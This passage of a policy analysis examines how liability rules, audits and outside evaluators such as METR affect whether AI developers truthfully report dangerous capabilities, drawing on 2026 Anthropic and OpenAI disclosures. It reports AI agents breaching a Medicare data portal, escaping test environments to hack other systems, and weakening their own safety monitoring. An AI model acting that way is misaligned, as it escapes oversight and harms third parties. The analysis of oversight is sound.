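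A conditional shield can avoid this by not protecting a developer that has misled its auditor. If a court could establish the deception half the time, concealment would carry an expected judgment of $5 million, and the developer would again choose the safeguards, but it would not if the chance fell below 40%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A developer with few records is well protected if victims must prove that it knew about the capability. But if the developer must prove that it tested properly and reported the results, poor records count against it, and it has a reason to test before anything goes wrong.

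## What developers have reported and what outside reviewers found

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much about their AI models that no law required, and outside reviewers with inside access checked some of it. These cases are too few to test the economic models, but they give some idea of how long a doubtful statement can go uncorrected and what happens to a company that reports its own failures.

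### What Anthropic has promised to report

Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It also promises one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so the policy doesn't limit how long the company can take to make it.

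Most of the dispute in 2026 was about the threshold for automated research, specifically whether AI progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the speed it would be about 81-fold.

Anthropic no longer promises to pause automatically at a threshold, a commitment that Semafor described as a "binary trigger". It now plans security research, central logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of its AI models' behaviour. In the economic models, dropping the pause lowers the reporting cost, r, because Anthropic has less to lose by admitting that it has met the threshold. However, the admission also protects the public less.

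Anthropic's employees are a further check. Since July, at least 200 of them must receive each Risk Report without redactions. Before that, all staff with regular clearance did. If each of the 200 independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a false statement, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its February Risk Report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

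Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, compared the rate of progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. On 8 July, Anthropic changed the threshold by adding a second comparison, with the fastest sustained rate it had observed before AI contributed much. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 times its old pace, and AI raised it to 1.6 times. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, enough for the April comparison, but less than twice the old pace, so it would fail the one added in July.

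Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The company saw less reason to expect further acceleration if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

On 14 August, Anthropic published its 186-page second Risk Report. The company disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). In the public report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

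*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's unpublished version was less definite than the published one. In the unpublished version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR read this version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In November, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

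On 26 October, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. In early November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the RSI threshold but said its current models had not crossed it, according to Hunt's *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (2026).

METR published two documents on 5 November. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data.

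Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The August wording had been in place for 12 weeks when METR publicly challenged it, and for nearly 13 when Anthropic made this statement.

### What METR measured

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

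The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

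METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the truth were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit one sudden jump with no other change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. An auditor who saw only the models Anthropic had released would have been less likely to detect the acceleration.

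### Error, measurement or understatement

Honest error could explain part of Anthropic's August estimate. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and one well-known researcher had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's best task-based tests could also no longer distinguish between its strongest models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company made a clearer mistake with its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. It disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in them.

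But an error about the speed of research can't explain the difference between the two versions of the August report, because Anthropic already considered a factor above 2 plausible and told METR so, but not the public.

Disagreement over measurement is easier to document, because people used different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what the speed would have been without AI. METR's index compares recent progress with earlier progress. Anthropic notes in its policy that a third possible measure, researchers' productivity, can more than double without doubling the rate of progress.

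One reason is that AI doesn't speed up every part of the work equally. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, their whole workload takes 55% as long as before, making them about 1.8 times as fast overall. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled such bottlenecks using Anthropic's figures, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Even if METR's central figures are right, it is unclear whether Anthropic met the July threshold. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. On this reading, Anthropic had doubled its old pace but not the pace it would expect without AI, and the threshold requires both. Expected progress could still meet the threshold, which is the basis Anthropic gave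 on 10 November.

Cotra (2026) disagrees in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

Strategic understatement would also fit some of the facts. Anthropic gained a little by staying below the threshold, since meeting it would have meant planning stronger safeguards, drawing unwelcome attention and possibly facing an outside review. The public wording was the version that made a crossing seem less likely, and Anthropic's redefinition of the threshold five weeks earlier had made it harder to meet.

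However, METR's staff had started work inside Anthropic two days before the company published the August report, and the company gave them the private version. A company that has just let in a likely auditor has little reason to conceal anything, unless it expects redactions to protect it. The redactions did not stop METR from publishing its criticism. These facts don't show what Anthropic's executives intended, and all three explanations could be partly true.

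The share offering may have affected the timing of the later statements. As the US Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*, a company can be liable for leaving a required fact out of a registration statement. Anthropic therefore had more to lose by saying nothing once it filed to sell shares. METR's findings came out in the same two weeks, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the filing from that of the outside review.

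### When companies report their own incidents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

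An incident shows that a model could do at least what it did under the conditions at the time, but not the most it can do. A model may have a dangerous ability without ever causing an incident. The 19 cases are therefore evidence that OpenAI will report embarrassing behaviour, but only weak evidence of how it would report that a model had crossed a capability threshold in a sealed test.

In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic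 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The dates don't support the conclusion that the FTC punished OpenAI for publishing its cases. The FTC began its investigation in the summer, so anything OpenAI first disclosed in October can't have prompted it. The July disclosures about the Hugging Face intrusion and similar escapes could have, but the known dates are too vague to tell, and the FTC might have learned of that intrusion from the victim.

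The link is more plausible in Europe. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, which is what the Commission had asked about. But the Commission had gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, so it could hardly have acted much earlier. Meta also disclosed a similar escape in July, but Bloomberg's report concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic.

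Other developers may believe that disclosure caused these investigations, even if it didn't, and that belief affects whether they report. Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A developer that expects the same treatment will add those costs to r.

In the running example, reporting costs 100 and the maximum sanction is 400, so the regulator has to audit 25% of silent developers. Suppose a full investigation costs a company another 40 in legal fees, staff time and delay. The effect of this added cost depends on whom the regulator investigates.

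| Whom the authority investigates | Cost of reporting | Loss if caught concealing | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| Only companies that report | 140 | 400 | 35% |
| Companies that report and those it catches, equally | 140 | 440 | 32% |
| Both, with a short inquiry costing 10 for those that report | 110 | 440 | 25% |
| Only companies it catches | 100 | 440 | 23% |

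The second row is the most worrying, because an authority that learns of problems mainly from companies' disclosures will mostly investigate the companies that disclose. In the fourth row, the authority still looks into every report, but needs no more audits than if it investigated nobody. This works as long as an inquiry costs an honest reporter no more than a quarter of what an investigation costs a company caught concealing, because r is a quarter of s.

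An authority can't accept every disclosure without investigating further. A company may report only part of what happened, or report it late, as the three-month delay before Australia heard about the Medicare breach suggests. Victims may need help that depends on a full account. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, with no satisfying explanation for why. When a company doesn't understand a failure, outsiders have good reason to examine the records. The authority could promise not to base a penalty on a prompt and complete report, and still investigate the cause.

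### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both arrangements are more generous than the terms of an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

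| Arrangement | What reviewers could see | What the company could do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review (20 October) | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's acceleration assessment (5 November) | Extensive internal data, plus interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| METR's standing access at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
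| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

A company's power to veto reviews does harm beyond any single veto, because readers can't see the reviews it suppressed. If a company commissioned ten reviews and vetoed the three critical ones, the public would see only the seven favourable ones. Anthropic did not veto or redact the misalignment review, although METR called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So in both of METR's reviews of the August report, the private evidence looked worse than the public version in at least one important respect.

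Standing access raises the audit probability, p, but not to certainty. METR's acceleration assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Six people could do around ten assessments of that size a year, enough to cover each of Anthropic's main thresholds more than once but not every claim about every model. Access also raises the detection rate, d, because evaluators can compare a statement with the company's own records. Access helps less when the tests are inadequate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

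Standing access makes each further check cheap, but the companies committed to it voluntarily, and no law requires either of them to keep the evaluators. In its S-1, Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but it wants other measures to slow AI development to apply across the industry (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

The evaluators may also have reasons to stay on good terms with the developers they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free tokens (computing credit for using the company's models). METR acknowledges that several developers have given it tokens and access. It probably depends more on the access, since an organisation needs a developer's permission to study frontier models from the inside. METR's published criticisms suggest that this dependence has not kept it quiet, although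 outsiders cannot know what it chose not to write.

Redaction limits what this access achieves. Apart from what METR noted, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withheld nothing important to the conclusions of METR's pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is legitimate if rivals respond to news of progress as they do in Ding's model, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for much of its case.

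A finding deters concealment only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. Suppose evaluators examine every important claim and detect 80% of concealed capabilities. With r = 100 and s = 400, deterrence still fails if the company leaves fewer than about 31% of their findings unredacted. A regulator could avoid this problem by reading the unredacted version in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report.

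### The capabilities nobody reported

As with violations in other industries, outsiders can count only the capabilities that developers report, unless an evaluator or an employee exposes a hidden one. A public record of five crossed thresholds looks the same whether developers crossed five or 20. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed the August report for including alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

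The companies in this record are also an unusual sample. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed accounts of their own failures and allow outside review, perhaps because they had less to hide or expected more scrutiny. Their behaviour is a poor guide to how developers that do neither would behave.

Even a count of the gaps that METR found would not give a rate of concealment, because METR did not choose its subjects at random. To estimate the rate, evaluators would have to examine randomly chosen models for which developers had reported nothing. If they examined ten and found no concealed capability, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 5%, they would have to examine 59 models and find no concealment in any of them. Both figures assume that an audit always detects a concealed capability.
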